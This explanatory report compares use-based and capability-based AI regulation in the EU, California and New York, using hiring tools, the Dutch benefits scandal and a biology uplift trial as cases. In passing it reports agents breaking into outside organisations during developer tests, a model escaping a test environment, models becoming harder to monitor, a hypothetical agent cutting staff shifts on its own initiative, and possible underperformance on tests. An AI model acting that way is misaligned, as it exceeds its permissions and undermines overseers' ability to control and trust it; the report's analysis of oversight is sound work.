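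If companies accepted high-risk status, they would have to manage risks and declare accuracy for every use they had not excluded. Annex III has about 25 entries. In the earlier example, expert judgements on 3,000 applications cost €20,000, so a test of that size for each entry would cost about €500,000. OpenAI could easily afford this, but a small start-up probably couldn't, and testing is only part of the work. Most companies would probably find it cheaper to exclude the uses and rewrite their advertisements.

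This leads to the opposite fear, that providers will use careful wording to avoid their duties. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether authorities may look beyond a provider's stated purpose to how people actually use an agent. If they may not, systems with large effects on people could escape the Act's main duties. The three researchers welcome the draft guidelines as "much-needed clarity", and the draft does let authorities look past a disclaimer to the marketing. But it doesn't clearly say what happens when the marketing matches the stated purpose and customers use the system for something else.

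Paragraph 12 requires a company to describe its limits but does not mention a technical block. A company that removed every reference to hiring from its advertisements and repeated the exclusion in all its documents would seem to pass the test, even if its own usage data showed that thousands of employers ranked applicants with the assistant every week. The second fear therefore looks better founded than the first. The Business Software Alliance's proposal would make the rules even easier to avoid, because a company would only have to present its assistant as "not specifically developed/designed" for high-risk uses, which is true of every general assistant.

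The Commission could reduce both fears in the final version, which it had apparently not published by late November 2026. Examples of sufficient limits would help honest companies. To close the larger gap, the Commission could state what a provider must do once it knows that customers routinely ignore its limits.

### Why agents are harder still

A chatbot ranks applicants only when someone asks it to, but an agent may begin a high-risk use without being asked. Suppose the retailer's shop manager tells an office agent to draw up the December rota. The agent finds the sickness and till records, concludes that three employees are unreliable and gives them fewer shifts. Drawing up a rota is not a high-risk use, but allocating work according to people's individual behaviour is. Neither the manager nor the company that sold the agent chose that use.

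Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would assess an agent's linked actions together if they jointly serve an "intended" high-risk purpose. Article 25 likewise depends on a party having changed the purpose. Neither rule clearly covers a purpose that emerged while the agent was working. The retailer would probably be responsible for the rota, because it was using the agent under its own authority. But it might learn what had happened only when an employee complained.

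Gardhouse and colleagues trace such problems to three assumptions behind the Act. The first is that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale. But what an agent can do depends on the tools, accounts and other programs that somebody connects to it later, and the model's developer can't foresee every risk that a particular combination will create.

The second assumption is that a system's risks stay fairly stable. The researchers illustrate the problem with this assumption using an experiment by Anthropic, in which its model Claude ran a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to anyone who asked. A few months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then moved to the headquarters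 of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Both trials took place in 2025, so we can't infer much from the losses about how well current agents would run a shop. The change between offices is more relevant to the law, because a provider that had assessed the agent only on Anthropic's premises would have had an accurate result that didn't predict well what happened next.

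An agent's task may also have no right answer. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which suits programs that recognise images or predict whether borrowers will repay. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast such programs with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Two competent officials could disagree about the same family, so an assessor would have to choose whose judgement to treat as correct before counting the agent's errors.

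The third assumption is that the people responsible have clearly separate roles. With agents, the model's developer usually has the most technical knowledge, the deployer knows the setting, and the firm between them depends on both. The researchers argue that agents widen these gaps in knowledge. Some safeguards, such as preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work best in the model itself. The Act places separate duties on the makers of the most capable models. Other risks appear only after the retailer connects the agent to its staff records.

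Supervision can also be split between authorities. If a laboratory sells an agent based on its own model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the agent. If a retailer then becomes the provider by using the agent for hiring, a national authority would probably take over, although the laboratory still runs the software.

The account of the three assumptions is somewhat too stark. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that operate with some autonomy and adapt after deployment. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life and monitor it after the sale. These duties let a provider notice that an agent has changed, but they apply only to systems already classified as high-risk. The classification is therefore the weakest point, since it depends on a purpose that an agent may not keep to.

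### Listing what an agent can do

The Act does not define "agent". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) consider this a deliberate choice by lawmakers, who wanted to regulate systems without updating the law for each new design. In their view, the rules that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the external actions it can take, and whose rights those actions affect.

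Two agents with nearly the same internal design can therefore fall under very different rules. An agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails is high-risk, while one that writes and tests code is mainly subject to transparency duties. EU cybersecurity law may also apply if the code goes into products for sale. A customer-service agent that handles refunds is subject to similar duties to the coding agent until a company connects it to decisions about credit or insurance.

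Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Duties still depend on use, but a list of what the agent can do replaces the single stated purpose. For the rota agent, the list would include "read sickness records" and "allocate shifts". Together, these entries would have shown the provider that the use was high-risk before anyone lost a shift.

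An inventory is much less informative when an agent has a web browser and can write and run its own programs, because an accurate entry under "external actions" would be almost anything a person can do with a computer. The provider can shorten the list by restricting access, and Nannini and colleagues want such restrictions to sit outside the language model. An instruction not to open the sickness records might fail, but an agent without a password for them can't read them. Restricting access also makes the product less useful, and companies sell agents largely on how much they can do.

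Official guidance on agents is thin. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the AI Office had issued nothing specific on them, and its help desk called its own thinking "only preliminary". The draft guidelines added a few lines about agents in May. Uuk reports that the Advisory Forum discussed agents in November as a possible subject for its future work.

### When a changed system becomes a new one

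A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If another party made the change, it may become the provider. Someone therefore has to decide whether a modified system is still the same system.

Even when the purpose stays the same, a change is substantial if it affects compliance with the requirements and the provider did not plan it in the first assessment. This test works well for a single large change, such as a new language model inside the ranking tool, but is harder to apply to many small ones.

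Suppose the ranking tool overlooked 2% of qualified applicants when the firm first assessed it, and each monthly update raises that figure by 0.1 percentage points. The firm compares each version with the previous one and investigates any rise above 0.5 points. After a year, the tool overlooks 3.2% of qualified applicants, but no update has triggered an investigation. If the firm had compared each version with the one it first assessed, it would have investigated in the sixth month. Comparing with the original version fits the law better, because the Act refers back to the initial assessment, but it requires the firm to keep the old results and a stable set of test cases.

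An agent can also change without any update. Many agents keep notes on earlier tasks and consult them later. After a hundred hiring rounds, such notes might lead an agent to favour applicants from one college, even though the model's parameters have not changed since the assessment. Under the definitions that Sun and colleagues proposed, the system would have changed but the model would not. If the notes came from the retailer's own hiring rounds, the software firm could say that the retailer had modified the tool, and the retailer could reply that it had only used the tool.

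Nannini and colleagues call this problem behavioural drift. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Whether this rules out agents in hiring depends largely on what counts as traceable. A provider could record what the agent stores, review it before the agent relies on it, or erase it after each hiring round. The agent would learn less from experience, but the provider could show that it was still selling the system it had assessed.

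The same question affects the exemption for older products, which ends when their design changes significantly. The provider of an older agent therefore has a reason to argue that it is still the same system, even if it now behaves very differently.

### Counting users instead

The EU can also regulate a general assistant without deciding what it is for. The Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms and search engines, places extra duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under that law. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

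According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*, OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature. That is about three and a half times the threshold. The Commission designated the online forum Reddit and the gaming service Roblox on the same day, bringing the number of very large platforms and search engines to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

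The companies have four months to comply, until about the end of 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) lists assessing and reducing systemic risks among the new duties. Under the Digital Services Act, these risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, children and mental health. OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year and pay for an independent audit. A breach can cost up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

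In the AI Act, "systemic risk" refers to dangers that come from the abilities of the most advanced models, but here it refers to the effects of a service that a large part of the public uses. A mediocre chatbot with 50 million users would fall under these duties, while a far more capable one with 5 million would not.

This approach suits harms that build up across many conversations, such as a tendency to give voters wrong information about an election or to encourage lonely teenagers to depend on a chatbot. Annex III lists neither as a use that a customer would choose, and a single conversation may not look alarming. OpenAI can study such patterns across all its users, whereas a deployer sees only its own users' conversations.

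It suits the hiring case less well. One manager who ranks 200 applicants with ChatGPT creates no systemic risk. If thousands of employers did the same and the assistant disadvantaged the same group each time, OpenAI might have to treat this as a risk to fundamental rights. But the rejected applicants would still not get the explanation of the assistant's role in the decision that the AI Act is meant to give them. An employer that used the same model through another firm's ranking tool would probably not be using the designated service.

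The label "search engine" also fits ChatGPT awkwardly. Asking about train times is a search, but ranking 200 uploaded CVs is less obviously one. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission to settle many of the open questions through its supervision over the following months.

Counting users is much easier than establishing a system's purpose, but it means the extra duties apply late. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT to the public for three years and nine months before the Commission designated it. A new assistant or agent can do considerable harm before it reaches 45 million Europeans.

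## How do capability-based rules work, and how do they differ?

The EU's capability-based rules impose duties that depend on what a model can do. They are in Chapter V of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models and which Parliament secured in the 2023 negotiations. In the retailer example, they apply to the laboratory that trained the language model, not to the software firm or the retailer. California and New York have since passed narrower laws on the same principle.

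### Which models the EU rules cover

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk have much heavier duties. The European Commission's *Article 51* (online text as of July 2026) puts a model in this group if it has "high impact capabilities". Recital 111, reproduced alongside Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, explains that such a model matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models.

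Establishing that takes tests, and people can argue about the results. Lawmakers therefore added a shortcut. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate this figure:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. The computer does about two of these to produce a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

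With 15 trillion training tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, while one with 405 billion parameters exceeds it at 3.6 × 10²⁵. A model trained on that much data reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also cross it if its developer used about 24 trillion tokens.

The formula is only a rough guide. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same 15 trillion tokens. The formula also leaves out the computation used to generate artificial training data, which Recital 111 includes in the total.

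Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the computing threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so they will often know before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

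The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, its test results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Two more criteria, the number of registered end-users and the model's impact on the EU market, concern its reach. The Act presumes that impact to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

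Neither of these describes what a model can do, so the EU's model rules are not purely about capability. There is a good reason to consider reach, since a mediocre model inside the payroll software of 10,000 companies could still cause trouble on a large scale. It is unsettled whether reach alone could justify a designation. Article 51 mentions "capabilities or an impact", but the definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

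### What the developer must do

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the text of the main duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

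The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Suppose the laboratory has trained a new model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Under the Code, it would go through these steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The Code names four that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. The laboratory must also look for others, such as large-scale threats to fundamental rights.
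2. **Evaluate the model.** The laboratory might give it 100 programs with known flaws and count how many it can break into without help.
3. **Set acceptance criteria.** The laboratory must specify how much risk is acceptable and then decide whether to go ahead with development, release or use. If its limit was 10 programs and the model broke into 40, it can't simply release the model as it is.
4. **Reduce the risk.** It could train the model to refuse certain requests, restrict access to vetted security firms, or both. It must also keep thieves from copying the parameters, since a stolen model comes without the company's filters.
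5. **Report incidents.** Deadlines run from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires providers to allocate four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate.

The third step has the same weakness as the test of the ranking tool, because the company sets its own limit. But the Code requires the company to write down the limit and justify it, which gives the Commission something to challenge.

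Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission by other adequate means that it does so. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

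Training the laboratory's model further on old job applications would rarely make the software firm the provider of a new model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify a model take on these duties only in exceptional cases.

### Where the Code considers deployment

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that its safety chapter concerns models, not systems. But its principle of "contextual" risk assessment requires signatories to consider, as far as they can foresee, the software around a model and the computing power available when people use it.

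A model that finds software flaws may point out a suspicious line of code if it can only answer questions, but it may break into a computer system if it can also run programs, read the error messages and keep trying. A laboratory that tested only the question-and-answer version would underestimate the danger.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of characteristic that the Code considers. Capabilities are what a model can do, propensities are what it tends to do, and affordances are what its setting makes possible. Affordances depend partly on the interface and the users, so even the Code, the EU's most capability-based text, does not treat risk as a property of the model alone.

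A laboratory can anticipate common settings, such as a coding assistant with access to a company's files, but not that a retailer in Germany will interview only the top 20 of 2,000 applicants. The Code covers the parts of deployment that many users share, but not the details that determine whether a particular applicant is considered fairly.

### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, it can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing a request for information even if the model is harmless, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block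 market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission's strongest power is to take a model off the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September 2026 that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In practice, the Commission started by requesting information. The AI Office's August requests included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler. In November, the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

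The Act may not fully cover models before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a company's test environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping that are not yet on the market, which suggests that it does not. But Article 55 mentions risks from "the development" of models, and providers must notify the Commission as soon as they know a model will cross the threshold. Both provisions suggest that the Act does cover such a model. The Court of Justice has not settled the matter.

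That gap weakens one of the main arguments for capability-based rules, that they can apply before anyone has chosen a use for a model. If the duties start only when a company puts a model on the market, they start at the same stage as the duties for products such as toys.

### California, New York and Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The 405-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation would therefore count as having systemic risk in the EU but not as a frontier model in California.

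Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

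SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The risk that a model will cause employers to reject a million people unfairly would not meet this definition, but it might count as a threat to fundamental rights in the EU.

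*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Gomez and others that compares how SB 53 and the AI Act handle incidents. The two laws use different categories of harm. Gomez and others also found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, so a model's repeated near misses could go officially unrecorded.

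Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

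Both laws mainly require developers to disclose how they manage risk. Neither prescribes particular tests or requires a state official to approve a model before release. An employer in Los Angeles or Buffalo that uses AI to rank job applicants has no duties under either law, though other laws may apply to it.

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. By July 2026 some members were proposing to require a "kill switch" that would let developers suspend or shut down a model that posed a severe risk, according to Soares. The Democrats won both houses in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. But a bill would normally need the signature of President Trump, who has called existential risk from AI a "hoax" (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI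 laws in court.

Capability-based rules are rarer elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that have no company training models above California's threshold, including the EU but not the United States or China. Prohibitions on what people do with a system were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

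Some people doubt that such jurisdictions should try. Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's argument that countries without a leading developer can't realistically constrain American laboratories and should concentrate on how people deploy AI. Another argument is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and merely write extra documents for Europe. The reply is that the Code's safety measures change the model itself, and adapting a model for each market is expensive, so what a company does for Europe may protect people elsewhere too. This wider protection is more plausible when a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests than when it adds a filter, which it can switch off outside the EU.

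### The two approaches compared

| | Use-based rules | Capability-based rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The intended purpose, such as ranking job applicants | What the model can do, or a stand-in such as training compute |
| Who bears the duty | The provider of the system and the deployer | The developer of the model |
| When the duty applies | Before sale for one purpose, and during use | Before release for any purpose, possibly during training, and afterwards |
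| What counts as evidence | Results on the task, with data and people like those in the real setting | Tests of dangerous abilities, attempts to defeat safeguards, and checks on security |
| Who pays | Many companies and public bodies, including small ones, for each system | A few large developers, for each model |
| Typical error | Missing a harmful use that is not on the list or that nobody declared | Missing a small or specialised model that is dangerous, or burdening a large one that is not |

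Capability-based rules do not take into account how the ranking tool affects job applicants. If the laboratory's model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, it falls below the EU's compute threshold. The laboratory then has to document the model, but the systemic-risk rules do not require it to test how the model ranks applicants. If the laboratory switches to the 405-billion-parameter model, the Code's full procedure applies, although nothing has changed for the shop's applicants.

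The larger model might benefit applicants indirectly. The Code lists discriminatory bias as a propensity, so the laboratory may test for it, and the result could improve every hiring tool built on the model. But the laboratory would be looking for large-scale effects and would not check whether a German retailer's cut-off score excludes people who write in their second language.

The model that finds software flaws shows the opposite problem. A security firm could sell it to companies as a tool for finding flaws in their own programs. Annex III does not list that purpose, so the firm would have no high-risk duties. A criminal could use the same model to find the flaws before the companies fixed them, without declaring any purpose. Only the model rules would require someone to measure this ability before release and decide who should have access.

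### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Critics of the threshold point out that training compute doesn't measure a model's ability. Two developers can each use 10²⁵ FLOP and produce models of very different ability because one had better data or algorithms. Training methods also improve. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then two years later a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold, would match one that had needed 10²⁵.

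The threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models above 10²⁵ FLOP that are far less capable than the best ones. Their providers could ask for an exception, but they would have to prove that they qualify. Training compute also doesn't measure how long a model works on an answer, which can make a large difference to how well it does hard tasks such as finding software flaws.

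Supporters can reply that compute has practical advantages over any test of ability. A developer knows the figure roughly before training starts, two engineers will usually get similar answers, and nobody can lower it by training the model to do badly on a test. In the EU, exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption about capability, which is still the legal criterion. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, and must change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

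The reply justifies using compute to decide which models to examine first, but not leaving the threshold unchanged. The text of July 2026 still had 10²⁵, the number lawmakers chose in 2023. Lowering it would catch more small, efficient models but also many harmless ones, while raising it would exclude more of both. The Commission can avoid this trade-off only by relying more on good tests.

### A biology model outside the definition

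A model can also fall outside these rules because it is too specialised. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies what is known about a protein, such as part of its sequence or the function it should have, and the model fills in the rest. This is useful for vaccines and medicines, but the researchers worry that it could also help someone develop a biological weapon.

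They divided a biological attack into seven steps and made what they call a subjective judgement that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They also cite other researchers who think that current biological tools probably don't make an attack more likely in practice. Their legal argument needs only the weaker claim that the danger is serious enough to require someone to assess it.

ESM3 seems to fall outside the rules that would require this. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 works with proteins, and the guidelines give models of "physical systems" as an example of what is not general-purpose. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Annex XIII mentions "biological sequences",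 but only general-purpose models can be designated.

Qureshi and colleagues add that even the smallest version of ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the lower threshold. This figure appears to be a mistake, because the formula gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for a model of that size trained on the 771 billion tokens they mention. The higher figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, if it went through the data a little more than twice during training.

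The correction widens the gap for the smallest version of ESM3, which worries them most because anyone can download it. The company that made ESM3 controls access to the larger versions and filters requests. With the correction, the smallest version seems to fall short of the lower threshold by a factor of about 15 and to fail the language test. Use-based rules don't help either, because Annex III has no entry for designing proteins.

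The Commission could rewrite its guidelines without amending the Act, since they are not binding and allow for case-by-case assessment. But if it dropped the language test altogether, a large weather model might count as general-purpose. A narrower change would treat a model as general if it can do many different tasks within a dangerous field. The Act requires "significant generality", however, and only the Court of Justice can decide whether skill in one science is enough. Even then, the small version would need an exception to the compute figure.

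### What the benchmarks cover

If compute is only a first filter, regulators need tests of the dangerous abilities themselves. Prandi and colleagues checked whether widely used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, could serve as those tests. They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had a language model sort them by the capabilities and propensities in the Code.

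On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned models' tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. These abilities matter most for loss of control, one of the four risks that every signatory must consider.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of the result. More than half of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was not designed to detect a model that copies itself. The researchers left out coding benchmarks, which might have revealed something about cyber-attacks. The sorting of questions into categories is also debatable. BBQ, a social bias benchmark, supplied 30% of the questions, yet discriminatory bias was not one of the two leading categories.

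Developers can also reply that they assess dangerous abilities through red teaming and special tests, not through these exams. The researchers conclude only that public benchmarks are insufficient "on their own". This is still a problem for regulators, because the tests that anyone can repeat mostly measure the wrong things, and many of the more relevant tests belong to the companies whose models are being assessed.

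### Relying on what developers declare

In November 2026 the organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made this complaint in an open letter to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments meet. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also call on the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

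A recent incident illustrates the concern about relying on companies. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of a serious incident in July from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

The Commission can check by demanding access to a model, consulting a panel of 60 independent experts, and receiving reports from whistleblowers and from companies that build on a model. But it is short of staff. Soares reports that the Commission's AI Office had 145 employees in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

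Use-based rules also rely on declarations, since the software firm will assess its own ranking tool. The two cases differ in the number of companies involved. A team of 38 could never examine every hiring tool in Europe, but it could examine the few most capable models each year if it had the equipment and access.

A claim about how much computation a model's training used is also easier to verify than a claim about what the model can do. If a computer chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector with the laboratory's records of chips, dates and electricity could tell whether a declared figure was plausible. To verify that a model broke into only 10 of 100 programs, the inspector would have to run the test again, with tools as good as the laboratory's and enough skill to notice if the model was performing below its ability.

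## Which harms does each approach catch, and which does it miss?

The ranking tool and the model that finds software flaws are invented examples that each fit one set of rules neatly, but real cases fit less well. In some, officials used simple programs on people who had little chance to object. In others, the danger is that a very capable model could help a criminal. In 2026, during tests by their developers, AI agents broke into outside organisations, although nobody had sold the agents for that purpose or told them to attack those organisations. For each case, it helps to ask which rule would have applied, who would have had to obey it, and when.

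### Simple models in sensitive uses

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to flag childcare benefit applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. Applicants without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores, as Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). An official checked the applications with the highest scores but got no explanation of the scores. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, often had to repay a year's benefit or more, sometimes tens of thousands of euros.

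Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. According to Statistics Netherlands, the authorities placed 1,115 children from affected families in care between 2015 and 2020, though the figure doesn't show that the debts were the cause. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021.

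The model was tiny by present standards. If it weighed 100 facts about each of a million applications, and training went through them 100 times, the usual formula gives 6 × 10¹⁰ training operations. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is more than 100 trillion times as high, and no plausible compute threshold would have been low enough to include the model. It also did only one job, so it was not general-purpose.

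The AI Act's rules on uses would have covered this system. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The exemption for minor tasks would not have applied, because the system profiled people. The tax authority ran the model for its own purposes, so it would have been both provider and deployer. Before using the model, it would have had to look for bias in the data, make sure officials could understand and overrule the scores, and assess the effects on families' fundamental rights.

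It is less certain that this would have prevented the scandal, because the authority would have assessed its own system without needing outside approval. Data protection law already applied, but the Dutch regulator did not fine the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful use of nationality until December 2021.

The model also caused only part of the harm, because it only chose whom officials checked. The rule that a small mistake could cost parents the whole benefit came from the authority's reading of the law, which the highest administrative court accepted until 2019. A perfectly fair model would have spread the resulting demands more evenly, but they would have been just as ruinous. Officials also stopped payments to hundreds of parents at once because they suspected a childminding agency.

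British police use software to compare images of suspects with millions of custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025. In searches for people who were not in the database, the software at one setting wrongly suggested a match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

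The setting determines how alike two faces must be before the software suggests a match. According to the *Guardian*, police chiefs learned of the bias in 2024 and greatly reduced it by making the setting stricter. They reversed the change the following month because the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The laboratory counted wrong suggestions, not wrongful arrests, and officers have to check each suggestion before acting on it. Still, the police chose between more leads and fewer errors without changing the underlying model.

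The AI Act doesn't apply in Britain. In the EU, such a system would be high-risk. Until harmonised standards exist, an outside body would have to check it before the police could use it. The provider would also have to declare how well it works for different groups. But a force that already has such a system may not have to meet these requirements until August 2030. The rules for general-purpose models would never apply, because the software only compares faces.

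Neither case is an argument against testing models. The laboratory found the bias by testing the software itself, and no single police force would have seen enough wrong matches to measure it. The bias and the setting together put people at risk, and only the police controlled how they used the results.

### Dangerous abilities in the wrong hands

Under rules on high-risk uses, authorities have no reason to examine a chatbot's model before a terrorist asks it for help. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures against it. Schwab and colleagues add that where prohibitions cover only what people do with a system, enforcement can begin only after harm occurs.

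Under the Code, the AI laboratory has to act before it releases the model. How much this protects people depends on how much more a determined person could do with the model than without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in a physical laboratory in Massachusetts in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The study's participants were 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. They got safety training but no lessons in laboratory technique, and they had to work out which materials they needed.

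The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models gave no significant advantage on this measure, though they may have helped with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

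The researchers later pooled the results of all the tasks. Their best estimate was that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than the headline result suggests, because so few people completed the central tasks. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to complete them. At the completion rate they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would mean language models raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

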